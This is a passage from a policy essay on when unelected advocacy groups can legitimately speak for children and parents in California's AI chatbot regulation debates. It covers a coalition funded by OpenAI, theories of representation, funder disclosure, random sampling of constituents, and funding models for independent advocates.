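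The organisations did much less for disadvantaged subgroups than for advantaged ones, and the number of people affected did not explain the difference. Officers tended to describe the advantaged subgroup's concerns as shared by everybody and the disadvantaged subgroup's as too narrow. Many sincerely wanted to help their worst-off members, but assumed that gains for other members would eventually reach them.

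Strolovitch did not study children's organisations, but the same thing could easily happen there. The June version of SB 1119 would have required companies to notify a parent within 12 hours if a child with a linked account appeared to be at substantial risk of harm. Most parents would probably want this, but the message could endanger a child whose parent is violent. The final law covers credible and imminent threats of suicide or self-harm, and bars companies from notifying the parent if that would put the child at risk of serious harm. Companies can connect the child to a crisis line instead.

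An organisation made up mostly of attentive parents might not think of that exception. A majority vote among its members, or among children in general, might not produce it either, because relatively few children need it. Organisers who want a spokesperson for children should therefore ask which children the organisation works with, and whether anyone else in the consultation knows about the rest.

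### When an unelected spokesperson is legitimate

Nobody elected Common Sense, EPIC or Fairplay to speak for children. If only elected representatives could be legitimate, these three groups and most charities would have to stop speaking for others. Two political theorists have tried to say when an unelected spokesperson is acceptable.

*The Representative Claim* (Michael Saward, 2010) examines claims to speak for others. The maker of such a claim presents a person or body as standing for a group, and an audience can accept or reject the claim. The maker's description of the group may not match the real people, as when a campaign speaks of "parents" as if they all wanted the same thing. Saward considers a claim democratically legitimate, at least for the time being, if enough of the people it concerns accept it under reasonable conditions for judging it.

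Saward distinguishes the maker of a claim to represent people from the body presented as their representative. In California, OpenAI's lawyers and the committee's public affairs firms presented the coalition as the voice of parents and children, but the public could see only the coalition. The lawyers and firms asked organisations to accept that claim and, by joining, to make it more convincing to others. An organisation that didn't know who was asking could not judge the request properly, so its agreement counts for little on Saward's account.

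Laura Montanaro's *The Democratic Legitimacy of Self-Appointed Representatives* (2012) argues that a self-appointed representative can give people a presence in a debate that would otherwise ignore them, which has democratic value when a decision affects them and they have no vote. But Montanaro also wants the affected people to have the power to authorise the representative and hold it to account. They can do this without an election, by joining an organisation, giving it money, protesting against it or leaving. The danger comes when the people who can do these things are not the people affected. A charity that depends on wealthy donors, for instance, may listen more to them than to the poor people it speaks for.

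Both accounts are hard to apply to young children, who can't judge a claim or withdraw their support. One might say that only results matter for them, so if a policy protects children, an AI company's funding of the campaign doesn't leave them worse off. A defender of the coalition could add that its principles were uncontroversial and that California later built a law on the ballot measure's framework, with support from several of the measure's critics.

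This defence has some force, but people have to choose a spokesperson before they know the results. A list of agreeable principles can also omit whatever is in dispute. "Hold companies accountable" may or may not include a family's right to sue, and an organisation is more likely to ask about that if it knows a company facing such lawsuits is paying for the list.

### Testing the coalition

Saward's and Montanaro's accounts suggest four tests for a spokesperson, which also work for the organisations that criticised the coalition.

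Representatives are authorised if the people concerned have agreed to be represented. The 14 organisations agreed to lend their names, though at least two did so under a misunderstanding. Children did not agree to be represented by either the coalition or the signatories of the March letter, so the critics cannot claim a better mandate from children than the coalition had.

The coalition did badly on accountability. A member that disliked its direction could leave, as two did, and so damage its reputation. But OpenAI supplied all the money and could have closed the coalition by withholding it. EPIC says it relies on support from individuals, who can stop donating. These donors are not necessarily children or parents, so this too provides only partial accountability to the people affected.

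The coalition's clearest failure was in disclosure. A small notice on an attachment is inadequate, and the March emails lacked even that. Common Sense was open about its partnership with OpenAI, but the available accounts do not establish how much it knew about the wording of the emails.

The power to object worked better, at least for organisations. Golin could refuse, two members could resign, and the critics could publish a letter and persuade legislators. They could do this because they had staff and access to journalists. A child or a casual user who objected would have found it much harder to get a hearing. Adam Raine's parents got one only after their son's death and a widely reported lawsuit.

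Organisers should not require all four. If they admitted only spokespeople whom the constituency had authorised, nobody could speak for small children, while a company's lobbyist would qualify because the company had appointed them. A ban on self-appointed advocates would therefore limit participation to the best-organised interests. Disclosure makes sense as a condition of entry, because any spokesperson can say who pays and who takes the decisions, even one whose constituents are too young to talk. Organisers can use the answers on accountability and objection to decide how much weight a spokesperson deserves, and must usually build a way for constituents to object.

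The law already lets parents make many decisions for their own children, but this doesn't make them spokespeople for children in general. No parent has authority over other people's children, and parents as a group can disagree with children as a group. *We Make Sure Kids' Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* (Reed, 2026) reports a national survey by Common Sense, where Reed works. Parents said, by 52 percent to 32, that using AI in the classroom was wrong, while children under 18 said by a similar margin that it should be encouraged. A coalition for "parents and kids" could not have represented both majorities on that question.

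### Naming the funder

California already requires a good deal of disclosure. *November 2026 Pending & Circulating Ballot*, a page from the state's political ethics commission (FPPC), lists the top contributors to ballot measure committees and links to records of contributions of $100 or more. The commission normally updates the lists every week. But someone who receives a coalition's email will find these records only if they suspect that a committee exists and look for it. The duty to print a notice on the February flyer probably applied only to the ballot measure. If so, it would have lapsed when the campaign began asking people to support general principles.

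The AI industry's political spending has increased interest in stricter rules. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors gave to industry-affiliated political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, and calls for laws that make the money easier to trace. Its proposals concern elections, but the organisers of a consultation could require every request for support to name the main funder in its first lines, in type as large as the rest. An organisation with five employees would then not have to investigate everyone who writes to it.

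Adam's Law takes a small step in this direction. When companies assess the risks of a chatbot, they must describe any child-safety organisation they consulted in developing new tests. They don't have to say whether they fund that organisation.

Disclosing who funds a group doesn't show how much influence the money buys. In May Reed publicly named Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit linked to OpenAI, among the supporters of a new Common Sense institute that will test AI products for children. OpenAI had opposed Common Sense's bill the year before and joined its ballot campaign in January, so outsiders may reasonably wonder whether the institute will judge ChatGPT strictly. The funding is not evidence that it won't, and Common Sense also supported SB 1119, which gave families more power to sue than the critics thought the joint measure would have. If the institute published every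 test result and the terms of its grants, people could judge it by its conduct.

### Asking a random sample

Organisers can check a spokesperson's claims by asking the same questions of a random sample of the people the spokesperson claims to represent. If a coalition says that most parents support a rule, but only 38 percent of 400 randomly chosen parents do, the true figure is probably between 33 and 43 percent, which would make the claim wrong. This would work well for casual users, who are adults and can answer for themselves.

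For families, the organisers would have to sample parents and children separately. Suppose the children in Common Sense's survey had answered in the opposite proportions to the parents, with 52 percent in favour of AI in the classroom and 32 percent against. A combined sample with equal numbers of each would show 42 percent on either side. The public would seem to have no clear opinion, even though a majority of parents were against and a majority of children were in favour.

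Sampling children is practical enough that Adam's Law requires it. By January 2028, and every two years after that, companies that let children use companion chatbots must test their safety features on representative samples of children and parents. But the companies run the tests themselves, and the tests only have to show whether people can find and use the features, not whether they think the rules are right. A consultation could ask similar samples about the rules, with someone other than the companies writing the questions.

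Such a survey would still miss some children. Researchers normally need a parent's consent to question a minor, and a parent who mistreats a child may refuse it. Very young children cannot answer. The organisers would also need to hear from staff at hospitals, schools and crisis lines, who know more about these children than a general survey could show.

A survey can also show that people disagree with their advocate when the advocate is right. Adam's Law limits children to two hours a day with a company's companion chatbots unless a parent changes the setting. Many teenagers would presumably vote against this, but a good advocate might still defend it. The organisers should expect the advocate to report the teenagers' view accurately and explain why it recommends something else. An advocate that claims teenagers support the limit fails the check, even if the limit is a good policy.

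### Paying for independent organisation

Unorganised groups often lack money, and a funder could give it to them without controlling what they say. The $10 million that OpenAI promised for the ballot campaign would have given 20 groups $100,000 a year for five years, enough for each to employ someone to follow technical discussions. Many small organisations could not do this during the drafting of the EU's code.

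The terms of funding matter more than the amount. If one company provides a group's whole budget and can withdraw it at any time, the group has good reason not to annoy that company. If ten companies each provide a tenth under five-year agreements, none of them can do much damage by withdrawing alone, although the group may still hesitate to criticise the industry. A compulsory levy on developers, paid into a fund they don't manage, would remove most of that pressure.

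California does something comparable when it regulates utilities. Its Public Utilities Commission can order a utility to pay the costs of groups that represent customers, if they contributed substantially to a decision. The groups don't need the utility's goodwill, but they are paid only afterwards, so the poorest may be unable to take part. Payment also depends on whether the commission considers their contribution substantial.

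Whoever distributes the money gains power over who speaks. A developer that distributed it could fund only groups that agreed with it, without telling any of them what to say. A panel of parents and older teenagers, chosen by lot and advised by people who work with children, would be harder to influence. Strolovitch's findings suggest that the panel should set aside part of the fund for groups that work with disadvantaged children, such as those in foster care, because large organisations are likely to put these children's concerns last.
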